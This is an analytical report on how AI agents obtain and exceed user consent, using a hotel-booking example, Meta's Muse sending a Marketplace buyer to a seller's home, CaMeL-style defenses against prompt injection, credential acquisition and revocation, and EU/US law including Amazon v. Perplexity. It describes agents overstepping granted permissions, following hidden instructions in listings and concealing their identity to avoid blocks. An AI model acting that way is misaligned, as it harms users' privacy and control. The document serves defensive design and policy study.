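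The rules had little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They then approved two-thirds of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. In a typical case, 61 per cent of those who saw a prompt for $12 travel insurance under their own rules approved it, compared with 35 per cent of the people who were asked about every action. Yan can't explain the difference, and the groups aren't fully comparable, because people with rules saw only the prompts that their rules produced.

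Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't require it, but someone who reads about the insurance and wants it has consented to it. The participants were also following a script, with no money or data of their own at risk. So the experiment is weak evidence about harm, but better evidence that a settings page with "ask" as the middle option won't produce a clear boundary. Even for private data, where "never" would have blocked both unwanted actions without interfering with the tasks, only 10 of 35 people chose it.

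The ConLeash participants were more willing to commit, possibly because they chose limits for a concrete action rather than for a whole category of future ones. The traveller likewise had a particular trip in mind, so she could state firm limits, "under €300" and "only to the hotel", without a settings page.

Sikkink's other condition, that someone can reconstruct the path, helps more with some actions than with others. If the assistant books the wrong room, a good record can help her obtain a refund. If it sends her passport number to the wrong company, she can use the record to see where the number went, but she can't undo the disclosure. On the Lisbon route, she may not even be able to find out where it went.

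His view is therefore convincing for searches, comparisons and other steps that are easy to undo, if software enforces the boundary and the calls don't carry details she wanted to keep private. It is much less convincing for disclosing sensitive data. For the Lisbon booking, it might be enough to prompt her once before the assistant sends the passport number and again before it makes a payment she can't cancel.

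## Keeping data and actions within what the user approved, and withdrawing permission

Software can keep an agent within what its user approved without asking her about every step, but it needs a precise record of her approval. The permission Matt Robb gave Meta's agent Muse shows how much an imprecise record can allow.

### The permission behind the home-address incident

A later report, EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*, explains why Muse could send a stranger to Robb's home without asking him. Robb had chosen "Allow Always" for Facebook Marketplace messages so that Muse could answer buyers without asking him each time. He later reviewed the activity with Meta and learned that this permission covered a reply template containing his address. He had expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit.

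*Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times from Muse's summary to Robb. The buyer arrived around 9:15 pm, at 9:27 received the message that Robb was there, and left at 9:38. David Singleton of the Muse team first responded that in similar reports, Muse had turned out to be following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb answered that Muse hadn't asked him about this sale until the buyer was already at the building. After the review, Singleton said Meta had found "no breach of privacy controls", according to EconoTimes.

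Both men can be right, because the setting allowed the message but Robb never agreed to the visit. In *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, Arntz (2026) describes the general risk that an agent will treat permission to reply automatically as permission to share sensitive information or commit the user to a meeting.

According to SiliconANGLE, Muse works inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates its activity, and Meta also uses a tool called Sentinel to check whether an existing policy authorises each transfer of data out of that machine. If Sentinel checked the message containing Robb's address, it presumably found such a policy, because Robb had tapped "Allow Always". Robb says that Meta intends to make the Marketplace prompt clearer.

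### Contextual integrity

Robb gave permission to reply to messages but didn't specify the circumstances in which his address could be given out. In her 2004 article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of information ethics, argues that privacy depends on such circumstances, and that sharing personal information is proper if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. A doctor may properly share a patient's diagnosis with another doctor, but not with the patient's employer.

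The theory describes a flow of information by five details: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the condition on which it passes. Nissenbaum calls this condition a transmission principle. Examples include the recipient keeping the information confidential and the law requiring the transfer. Most of the details in Robb's case were ordinary, since sellers often give buyers their address. But a seller normally does so after agreeing to a sale and a time, and that condition was not met.

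The traveller's passport number could take several routes, and the norms of hotel bookings don't always match her instruction to give it "only to the hotel":

| Flow | Condition | Norms of hotel bookings | Her instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From her to the hotel, at the desk | To register her as a guest | Fits | Fits |
| From the hotel to the authorities | Where the law requires hotels to report guests | Fits | Breaks the literal wording, though she would probably accept it |
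| From her assistant to the hotel, through the tool server and the aggregator | To complete the booking | Arguably fits, because booking sites often collect guests' details for hotels | Breaks it |
| From the tool server to the analytics firm | To study how people use the tool | Doesn't fit | Breaks it |

Contextual integrity therefore can't replace her consent. It is more useful as a default for everything she didn't mention, and a one-sentence instruction leaves most things out.

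It is a rough default, though, because there are no settled norms yet for what a tool server may do with a booking an agent makes. Established practices can also be bad, as advertising shows. Nissenbaum allows for this by asking whether a flow of information serves the purposes of its setting, but people can disagree about the answer, and a program can't look it up.

### How information-flow control works

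Once somebody has decided which flows are acceptable, information-flow control can enforce the decision in ordinary code. Access control decides whether the assistant may read the passport number at all. Information-flow control also governs what the assistant may do with it afterwards. For the Lisbon booking, it could work like this:

1. **Labelling.** When the assistant reads the passport number, software attaches a list of permitted recipients, which here contains only the hotel. The travel dates get a longer list: the hotel, the tool server and the aggregator.
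2. **Tracking.** The labels follow copies, summaries and translations. If the assistant writes a note that draws on both the passport number and the dates, the note may go only to recipients that appear on both lists.
3. **Checking.** Before any data leave, the software compares the recipient with the list. The hotel is on it, so a direct message to the hotel may go. The tool server isn't, so the software blocks the call.

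If R(x) is the set of permitted recipients for an item x, the rules for the second and third steps are:

```
R(note) = R(passport number) ∩ R(dates) = {hotel}
send(note, recipient) is allowed only if recipient ∈ R(note)
```

A simple filter that searched outgoing messages for the number would miss it if the assistant spelled it out in words, but the label would still apply because it depends on where the text came from. The Cumulative Consent Ledger tracks origins in a similar way, partly so that a person can see them.

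A second kind of label records whether the software should trust an item. Text from a hotel listing is untrusted, so it may supply a price but may not determine who receives the passport number. This protects against hidden instructions in a listing even if they mislead the model.

Data can also leak without anyone copying them. If the assistant used one booking site for EU passports and another for all others, its choice would reveal something about her passport to both the site and the tool server. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes LLMbda, a formal model of how labels spread through conversations and generated code. Computer-checked proofs show that, within this model, there is a limit to how far a change in protected data can affect what an outsider sees.

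### What the labels cost

Labels spread, and they can block harmless actions. If the hotel's confirmation e-mail contains the passport number, and the assistant reads it to tell an airport taxi when to come, the message to the taxi firm inherits the "hotel only" restriction. Someone has to write an exception that releases the arrival time. Security researchers call such a release declassification, and a careless exception lets restricted data leak.

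*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system in which one language model sees the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads untrusted material, such as hotel listings, but can't call any tools. A separate software interpreter runs the program, records which values depend on which others, and checks a policy before each tool call.

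On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its protections in force, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. That is a modest drop in exchange for a guarantee that doesn't rely on a model spotting an attack, though the figures come from 2025 models and the guarantee covers only what the policy prohibits.

In CaMeL, developers set that policy, not users. Michael and Roesner note that nobody had yet extended it to permissions set by individual users. They found a similar limit in other systems that use labels, where users can often label their own request but not outside data or tools. The traveller's rule about her passport would then depend on whether a developer had thought of it.

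Checks on tool calls also miss the data sent to the agent's provider. Most agents send their input to the provider's servers for processing, so the passport number has left her phone before any such check runs. Of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only GAAP accounts for users who don't want the provider to have their data.

When a call is blocked, the assistant may find another way to do the task. Zhou and Zhang argue that an agent should compare plans before it asks for more access. It should look for an adequate plan that needs only the permissions the user has already granted, or A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs and G is the set granted. For example, one Lisbon hotel may require a passport number in the booking form, while another lets guests show their passport at the desk. Entering the number is necessary for the first plan but not for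 the task, so an agent that presents only that plan makes the disclosure look unavoidable.

### Deriving a policy from the user's request

Few people will write rules or label their data, so some systems predict a policy without asking the user for one. Five of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's review do this, typically using the request or what the agent is doing.

The methods rely on different evidence. Conseca uses only context the developer has marked as trusted. For the traveller, this could include her request and perhaps her calendar, but not the text of a hotel listing. DRIFT predicts the sequence of tool calls the task needs and limits their parameters, then revises the plan as results come in. MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers the agent's proposed plan.

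A derived policy that is too broad is harder to catch than one that is too narrow. If the policy is too narrow, the assistant gets stuck and the traveller finds out, but she would see no sign that it was too broad. She is also unlikely to find the mistake by reading the policy, since deriving it saves her work because she doesn't have to read it. For example, a model might reasonably decide that "the hotel" includes the aggregator that takes its bookings, and every later check would then let the aggregator have her passport number. Robb's case involved a similar leap, from "answer messages" to "arrange a visit".

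New information during the task makes this worse. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between evidence that settles a choice within the user's permission and a request that would enlarge that permission. The assistant can check the hotel's official page to learn which e-mail address belongs to the hotel. But if a listing contains a request to send a copy of the passport to a "verification" address, complying would add a new recipient, which only the traveller can approve. Progent, another system in their survey, requires approval for such changes. That seems the right default, since a mistaken initial guess then at least can't be widened without her knowledge.

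A service can't enforce the limits in even a correct policy if it receives only a broad scope such as "manage bookings". To keep the limits in force, Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool come with an effect contract, which describes what the tool may read, send and change, and who receives the data. Software could compare the contract with the policy before each call. If the traveller's tool server added an analytics package, its "search hotels" tool would keep the same name and fields, but the contract would have to list the analytics firm as a new recipient, and the assistant would have to check whether her permission covered it. The check depends on an accurate contract, and the company that writes the contract may prefer to leave the analytics firm out.

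### Authority that appears during the task

A permitted call can also give the agent access it didn't have before. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The price, payment and delivery all pass their checks, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks, so the agent can do far more than anyone intended.

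Spending limits don't prevent this, since an agent can sign up for four free services when its user wanted one. A refund may not undo it either, because the credential may still work.

In the Lisbon booking, the aggregator might open an account in the traveller's name, store her card there and return a login token to the assistant. The assistant could then use that token to change or cancel the booking, or to make another one next year. The traveller asked for a room and didn't mention an account.

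Zhu and Wang would treat delivery and use as separate decisions. When a service returns a resource, software puts it in a vault that the agent can't open. The software then uses the provider's records to establish what the resource can do, and releases it only if that is within the user's limits. If the records are missing or ambiguous, the resource stays in the vault. The agent never gets the credential itself, only a handle, which is a reference that works only through the controlling software.

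In their tests, the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang also ran 18 cases connecting MCP calls to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a container without authorization. Because Zhu and Wang devised the cases themselves, the results show that the method works as specified, but not how often agents acquire too much in practice or how many useful tasks the vault would delay.

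The method also requires every new resource and every later use of it to pass through the controlling software. A travel site that e-mails the traveller a password bypasses that software. The vault also restricts only the assistant, so the aggregator still has the traveller's account and stored card whether or not the assistant can use them.

### Withdrawing permission in three layers

The law lets people withdraw consent at any time, but in practice "disconnect" can mean three things. The authorization server can stop issuing new tokens, which is easy. Services can stop accepting existing tokens. Recipients can delete the data they hold, which is very hard.

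Suppose the assistant receives a token at 10:00 that is valid for an hour, and the traveller changes her mind ten minutes later. The tool server checks only the token's signature and expiry time, which is a common arrangement because it is fast:

| Time | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The authorization server issues the token | The assistant can search and book |
| 10:10 | The traveller disconnects the assistant | The authorization server refuses new tokens |
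| 10:20 | The assistant, or anyone else with the token, tries to book | The tool server accepts the booking |
| 11:00 | The token expires | The tool server refuses further calls |
| After 11:00 | The aggregator and others still have her details | They need no token to read their own records |

The token still works for 50 minutes after she disconnects the assistant, long enough to complete a booking that takes 20. A well-designed assistant would delete its token at that point, but those 50 minutes matter if an attacker has a copy or the assistant keeps using its own.

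A token that expires after five minutes would cut the delay to five minutes at most. The tool server could instead check the token with the authorization server before each call. This would end access almost at once, but every call would take longer, and bookings would stop whenever the authorization server was unavailable.

Another safeguard is to keep the credential away from the agent. In SUDP, which Zhou and Zhang also cover, a custodian holds the credential, checks that the user approved the exact operation, and then carries it out. If the user withdraws permission, the custodian can refuse further operations. This works for a login, which the agent never needs to see, but not for a passport number that the hotel has to read.

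Some research systems make it hard to withdraw permission even from the user's own agent. Michael and Roesner found two that let users change permissions only between sessions, so the traveller would have to end the task first. Two others learn new rules from her answers to prompts but give her no way to reverse those rules.

### Requests already under way

Withdrawing a token doesn't cancel a request that a service has already received. If the assistant sends a booking at 10:09 and the connection then fails, it has no confirmation at 10:10, and the traveller doesn't know whether she has a room. Withdrawing the token prevents a second attempt, but somebody still has to ask the aggregator whether the first one went through.

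Zhou and Zhang propose that the system keep a record of such a request, the permission behind it and its unknown outcome. Until someone resolves the outcome, the system should count the room as possibly booked. The same record helps when two agents share a limit. Before one agent books, it reserves the one booking the traveller allowed, so the other can't book as well. The system has to check the limit and reserve the booking in one step, or both agents could reserve it.

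Software engineers have used reservations like this for decades, along with identifiers that let a service recognise a repeated request. Agents make them less reliable, because an agent that gets no reply may try different dates or another booking site instead of repeating the request, and the new request won't match the old one.

### Revoking permission along a delegation graph

If the assistant has passed some of its authority to other agents, withdrawal has to reach them too. These delegations may branch and meet again, forming a graph rather than a single chain. For example, the traveller's hotel assistant and a separate flight assistant might both use the same search agent.

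VERA, one of the designs in Zhou and Zhang's survey, revokes individual links in the graph. If the traveller cuts the link between the hotel assistant and the search agent, the search agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent path still leads to it, such as the one through the flight assistant. Without this rule, ending one task could break another that she still wants.

The rule may surprise her if she has lost trust in the search agent and wants it to have no access at all, because cutting one link won't achieve that. The screen where she withdraws permission should therefore distinguish between ending a task and excluding an agent. MiniScope uses a simpler rule, invalidating every session token that depends on the authorization the user revoked.

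In both designs, revocation blocks later requests for access but doesn't retrieve data, so a company that has already copied the traveller's details still has them. Zhou and Zhang write that information already delivered "cannot be recalled through access revocation". For example, if VERA disconnects a search agent at 10:10, the agent still has whatever it stored at 10:05.

Data already shared can remain after a user withdraws permission, even within a single company's products. OpenAI's "always on" agents, called dots, can share memory with ChatGPT. Sataua reports that a user can turn the sharing off but has to request separately that information the agent has already received be deleted.

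### Services outside the system

All these controls depend on the systems that apply them. The assistant's software can track the passport number as far as the tool server. If the tool server applies the same labels, the restriction can extend to the next service. Once the number reaches a company that doesn't take part, that company may ignore the label, much as it could ignore a TC String, and only contract and law limit what it does with the number.

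Those limits can still matter. The tool server's operator could require its partners to delete guests' data on request, and the traveller may have a legal right to deletion. But in either case, someone has to know which companies to contact. Jenkins and colleagues note that legal duties usually apply to particular roles and sectors, which don't correspond neatly to an agent's whole workflow.

The records needed to trace the data can expose the user, as a full delegation chain can. Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered logs, access based on a person's role, and different retention periods for routine data and evidence. For the Lisbon booking, a log could record that the aggregator received a passport number at 10:05 without storing the number itself.

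## Whether an agent can consent for its user, and who answers for the result

If a company ignores the limits attached to the traveller's data, she has to rely on the law, and the outcome may depend on what she agreed to. On the Lisbon route, her assistant probably did the agreeing. Suppose the aggregator's last page has a single button, "Agree and book", and the assistant clicks it while her phone is in her pocket. That click could accept a contract for the room, authorize a payment and consent to some use of her data. Different laws govern the three acts, and they treat the same click differently:

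| Act | EU | US | How firmly the rule covers AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a contract | The booking binds her if the assistant had authority, or reasonably appeared to | Software can form a contract that no person reviewed | Fairly firmly, until the agent goes beyond its instructions |
| Authorizing a payment | Her bank must normally check that she approves this amount and this payee | She bears only a small part of the loss from an unauthorized charge | The rules apply, but "unauthorized" is unclear when her own agent paid |
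| Consenting to data use | She must make a specific and informed choice | Companies may use most data until she objects, but often need consent for sensitive data | Weakly, because neither system has a general rule on consent given by software |

### Accepting a contract

American law on contracts made by software is older than language models. The main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Under Massachusetts's version of section 14, published by the Massachusetts General Court as *Automated transactions; contracts*, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A program and a person can also form one. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that shopping agents can probably bind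 their users.

UETA applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, as Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* points out. More importantly, section 14 establishes only that software can make a contract. If the assistant books the €900 suite in Madrid, section 14 doesn't settle whether the traveller authorized the booking or has to pay for it. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* argues that many apparent disputes about whether an agent formed a contract are really about who acted and with what authority.

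The official commentary on UETA tends to support the hotel's position. It treats an electronic agent as a tool, and a person who uses a tool generally answers for the results. The drafters expected that software might one day act autonomously, and they left it to the courts to adapt.

The Future of Privacy Forum reads UETA as letting people cancel an automated purchase if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error, and notes that companies can't remove this right by contract. This gives makers of agents a reason to add confirmation screens. But the clause concerns a person's error while dealing with someone else's program, such as typing "22 nights" into a booking site, and may not cover an error by the traveller's own assistant. The Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* goes further and lets a court grant relief when two programs make a contract through an "electronic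 mistake". But it covers computer information, such as software licences, not hotel rooms.

In Europe, an AI agent has no legal personality, so consent always comes from a human (Rida, 2025, *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*). Rida describes the agent as a technical means of expressing someone's will, but also applies the law of agency, under which a representative can bind someone only within the powers that person granted.

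These two descriptions lead to different results if the assistant books the suite. If the law treats the assistant like a human representative, the booking doesn't bind the traveller unless the aggregator had good reason to believe she had allowed it. If the assistant is only a tool, the booking is her own statement, wrongly transmitted, and to escape it she has to prove a mistake the law accepts as an excuse. Rida favours the first result. A signed AP2 mandate would help the traveller in both cases, since an aggregator that had received her €300 limit could hardly claim to have misunderstood.

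EU consumer law is also written for a person at the screen. The seller must label the final button so that the consumer acknowledges she will have to pay, and the rules don't specify whether software can acknowledge this for her. The usual 14-day right to cancel an online purchase doesn't cover hotel rooms for fixed dates, so she couldn't use it to cancel the non-refundable bunk in the dormitory.

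The European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) presents draft rules for AI applications that consumers use to make contracts. The rules have no legal force unless legislators adopt them.

### Degrees of delegation, and authority in a digital wallet

Rida distinguishes four levels of delegation, each with heavier legal requirements than the one before:

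| Level | An example for the traveller | What the law mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistance | The assistant finds a room and she confirms it | The ordinary rules for online contracts, and telling her that she is dealing with AI |
| 2. Low-risk automation | It renews her travel insurance below a price she set | Clear information and no manipulative design |
| 3. Acting on her behalf | It books the hotel while she is away | Authority that others can verify, and strong customer authentication if money moves |
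| 4. Orchestration across services | It compares hotels, books one, pays and forwards the invoice to her employer | Precise contract terms, budgets, lists of permitted services and a way to stop it |

The levels are useful because they tie the safeguards to what the agent does rather than how advanced it is. They work less well for data. At level 1, the agent spends none of the traveller's money without her approval, but the tool server may already have sent her searches to an analytics firm.

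Level 3 depends on proof of authority, which could be stored in the EU's planned digital identity wallets. The revised eIDAS regulation on electronic identity requires EU countries to offer their residents a wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet can hold attestations, which are signed statements that others can check, such as Rida's example, "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y". A merchant anywhere in the EU could verify such a statement, and courts couldn't reject it merely because it is electronic.

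An attestation would contain much the same information as an AP2 mandate but have firmer legal standing. Like a mandate, it would prove that the traveller approved certain limits, but not that the booking was the one she wanted. Acceptance may take years. Rida expects that banks, telecoms companies and some others will have to accept the wallet where the law requires strong identification, but a small booking site may not have to. Even a company that accepts the wallet as proof of identity may not be able to process an attestation about an AI agent.

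### Authorizing a payment

The EU's second Payment Services Directive normally requires strong customer authentication for online payments. The payer has to prove who she is with two of three things: something she knows, something she has and something she is. A phone and a fingerprint would be enough. The check must also be tied to the exact amount and payee.

The assistant can't supply the traveller's fingerprint, and the amount and payee are still undecided when she puts her phone away. A payment made in her absence therefore has to qualify for an exception to the authentication check. Banks may skip the check for some low-risk payments of up to €500 if their fraud rates are low enough. A merchant may also collect a payment later under an arrangement that the customer authenticated at the start, but this suits a subscription better than a hotel that the assistant has not yet chosen.

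If a payment was unauthorized, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The payer loses at most €50, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If her bank didn't require strong authentication, she loses nothing unless she committed fraud. She may also recover a payment she authorized, if she approved it without an exact amount and the merchant charged more than she could reasonably have expected. This might help her if the charge was €900 for a suite, but not if it was €60 for a dormitory bed.

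US law doesn't impose a comparable check on every online payment. It protects consumers mainly by capping their losses from unauthorized credit and debit card charges at $50, though the debit card cap rises if they don't report the problem within two business days.

The difficulty is how the law defines "unauthorized". A credit card charge doesn't count as unauthorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. A debit payment usually doesn't count either if the customer gave her card or login to the person who made it and hasn't told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Congress wrote these rules for people who lend out their cards. If courts apply them to software, a traveller who gave her AI assistant her card details may have no protection against a purchase she would never have approved.

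The rule is reasonable for a card lent to a relative, because the bank can't know what the cardholder told the relative. It is less reasonable when an agent sends its limits with the payment, because a bank that received a €300 limit and paid €900 had the information it needed to refuse.

### Consenting to the use of data

Contract law protects a party that reasonably relies on appearances, so an assistant with apparent authority can bind the traveller to a booking she didn't want. For consent, the GDPR instead requires that she herself make an informed and specific choice, and the company must be able to prove that she did. The assistant's click could therefore commit her to the room without being valid consent to advertising.

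The GDPR has no rule on software consenting for an adult. Under its preamble, people can consent by choosing technical settings, so they don't have to click on the website concerned. An agent can probably pass on a user's decision to consent, but it can't make that decision for them. If the traveller learned what a particular hotel wanted to do with her e-mail address and told her assistant to agree, the assistant could presumably pass on her answer. But if she only told it to accept whatever the booking required, she would have chosen neither the company nor the purpose.

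Websites will have trouble telling whether a person or an agent accepted a cookie notice, because an agent that operates an ordinary browser may produce the same click as a person. Many notices also make accepting easier than refusing, so a site could collect thousands of records of consent that no person gave.

In the US, most state privacy laws let companies use ordinary personal data until the consumer objects, but many require consent for sensitive data. California's statute allows a guardian or someone with a power of attorney to consent for a consumer, but it doesn't mention software. Under the same statute, accepting broad terms of use isn't consent. An assistant that clicks "I agree to the terms" in California would therefore have difficulty giving valid consent, for both reasons.

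### Why software can refuse more easily than it can consent

Several US states already let people use software to refuse the sale or sharing of their data. Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a browser setting that sends the user's objection to every site she visits. Zimmeck's *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU?* reports that at least 385,000 websites have implemented it. California, Colorado and Connecticut are among the states that have adopted it, and from 2027 California will require every browser to offer such a setting.

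Article 88b, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 and the Council dropped in June 2026, would let people in the EU express their choices automatically, for instance through a browser. Publishers and advertisers had argued that they would be unable to obtain consent effectively and would lose a third of their advertising revenue. Zimmeck thinks this is exaggerated, because targeted ads bring publishers only about 4 per cent more revenue than other ads. Zimmeck founded GPC and so has a stake in the argument, but the advertising market has not yet collapsed in any of the US states, which lends the claim some support. The article could still return in negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission.

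Zimmeck concedes that GPC can express refusal but not consent. Its designers built it for American laws under which users opt out. The format could change to include consent, but no change of format would solve the legal problem that a consent signal would face.

A refusal can cover companies the user has never heard of, because she needs no information about a company to keep her data from it. Consent has to be specific and informed, so a standing "yes" to unknown recipients fails both conditions. If her software refuses something she would have allowed, she can usually change the answer later, but if it wrongly agrees, other companies may already have her data by then.

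Her instruction, "Nobody may have my passport number except the hotel", combines a standing refusal with consent. Software can apply the refusal to any company, but the assistant can apply the consent only after working out which company is the hotel and whether the aggregator may act for it.

A refusal can also be too broad. If the traveller refused all sharing with other companies, nobody could book her a room. Global Privacy Control avoids this by dealing mainly with selling and sharing data for advertising, where a refusal rarely prevents the service from working. But browsers send the signal to websites, so it doesn't cover the many tool calls that never pass through a browser. An assistant could include the same refusal in a tool call, but the tool server would need a field for it, and the server's operator would need a duty to honour it.

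### Which company answers for the data

A company that relies on a legal ground other than consent still has duties under the GDPR. Those duties depend on whether the company is a controller or a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf and under its instructions.

The newest detailed guidance on agents is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a 71-page document that Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published in February 2026. It lists threats and protective measures for controllers and processors. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the AEPD considers an agent a technical means of processing and attributes the processing to the organisation that deploys the agent and determines the purposes of the processing. That organisation therefore remains responsible even if the agent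 chose a step by itself.

The AEPD sorts outside services by what they do, according to Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection*. A service that returns non-personal data and can't identify the user falls outside data protection law. A service that processes personal data to make the agent work is typically a processor. When an agent consults another organisation's register, the exchange may be between two controllers.

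Applied to the Lisbon booking, this would probably give the following roles:

| Company | Likely role | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Company behind the assistant | Controller, if it offers the assistant to private users | If the traveller's employer provides the assistant, the employer is probably the controller and this company its processor |
| Weather service that receives only "Lisbon" and a date | None | An identifier that lets the service recognise her |
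| Tool server | Processor, if it only carries out the assistant's requests | Using her searches for its own purposes would make it a controller |
| Aggregator and hotel | Separate controllers, each with its own dealings with her | An aggregator that only passes on the hotel's bookings could be a processor |
| Analytics firm | Processor for the tool server's operator | Using the records to build its own products |

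The traveller herself is unlikely to have these duties, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities. The exemption doesn't cover the companies that provide the means for those activities. By the reasoning in the IAB Europe rulings, companies that decide together why data is processed could also be joint controllers for part of the route.

The roles of controller and processor depend on facts that change during a task. The same tool server could be a processor for the booking and a controller for its usage statistics. A processor also needs the controller's authorization before it brings in another processor. If an agent picks a new tool mid-task, that authorization and the required contract may both be missing.

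The UK's ICO, much like the AEPD, holds that organisations stay responsible for agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems. Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report* (2026) quotes the ICO as saying that AI agency "does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility". But the ICO's January report sets out early thinking, and Inside Privacy notes that it expressly says it is not guidance. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) said that the ICO was updating its guidance on automated decisions and preparing a statutory code with implications for agents.

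In September 2026 the ICO published research on AI in advertising. The programme for IAPP's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a conference session that drew on the research, lists risks including opaque data flows, unclear roles and agents acting beyond their intended purpose.

### When the user says yes and the platform says no

A traveller can give her assistant clear permission and still have a website turn it away. Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity is the main American case on this conflict. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that can shop on Amazon from the user's account. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the launch that the agent was not welcome. The agent didn't identify itself to the site. If it had, Amazon could have blocked it.

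Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court temporarily banned Perplexity's agent from Amazon's store. The court found strong evidence that Perplexity entered users' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on 4 August. As Judge Smith (2026) described it in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, the agent takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that it was the user who "accessed" Amazon, with the agent as a tool. Because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, the court resolved any ambiguity against liability. It also worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals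 of ordinary users who helped the agent gain access.

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction against Perplexity's AI agents by deciding who had entered Amazon's computers, so it didn't need to decide whether the entry was authorized. In *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, the Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision as "a win for user control". That is true of the outcome, but the court didn't hold that a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal. In an earlier case that remains precedent, the same court held the company Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, although users had agreed to take part.

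WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the ruling the first by a federal appeals court on agents and the CFAA. The ruling may not cover agents that work differently. Comet runs on the user's computer, whereas Meta's Muse works in a virtual machine. If that machine runs on Meta's servers, Meta's own computers contact Amazon, and Amazon could argue that Meta gains access itself. Smith left open whether a company could control an agent in a way that means the company itself enters Amazon's servers. For now, a user's right to send an assistant might depend on where the assistant's software runs, which would be odd.

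On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Amazon then turned to contract law, which the August opinion had expressly left available. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). On 20 September it had begun blocking Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent violates Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed".

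The conflict is partly between two agreements by the same person. A traveller may tell her assistant today to use a travel site, having accepted terms that forbid agents years ago, probably without reading them. Those terms could let the site close her account, even though today's instruction is a much better expression of what she wants.

Amazon compares shopping agents with food delivery apps, which in its view should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta said at the launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon runs a similar service, which weakens its position. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Amazon's "Buy For Me" feature sends customers' payment details and addresses to other merchants so that customers can buy from them without leaving Amazon.

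*Delegation Rights* compares three ways to decide whether a user's agent may act on a platform. If platforms decide, they can protect their systems, but they can also wait until users and developers have invested in an agent and then demand better terms or shut it out. If users decide, agent makers have too little reason to prevent harm to other people. Under the third option, certification, a platform couldn't refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but the agent would have to be authorized, revocable, auditable and careful with data. Certification does best in the paper's simulations, though they only illustrate the model and don't estimate any real dispute.

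Certification would also address the reason Perplexity's agent did not identify itself, which is that sites can block agents that do. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would be fairer if it also limited the grounds on which sites may refuse them. But someone would have to run the certification, and the large platforms would have both the expertise and an interest in making it difficult.

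### Duties that don't depend on a click

Because so many of the agreements made along the way are doubtful, some protections should apply whatever the user or her assistant clicked. The first is a duty of loyalty. A human travel agent who secretly takes a commission from a hotel normally breaches this duty to the client. Under the standard American restatement of agency law, a computer program can't be a legal agent, so the duty would have to fall on the company behind the assistant. The Future of Privacy Forum reports a growing debate about whether such companies owe fiduciary duties, which would require them to put the user's interests ahead of their own. The Forum adds that a provider may already violate competition or consumer law if it makes sellers pay to be listed or favours its own goods.

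A duty of loyalty would cover cases that consent records miss. If a €286 hotel is ranked above a better one for €240 because of a commission, booking it is still within the traveller's limits and every signature is valid. She doesn't know to complain, because she never sees the other hotel.

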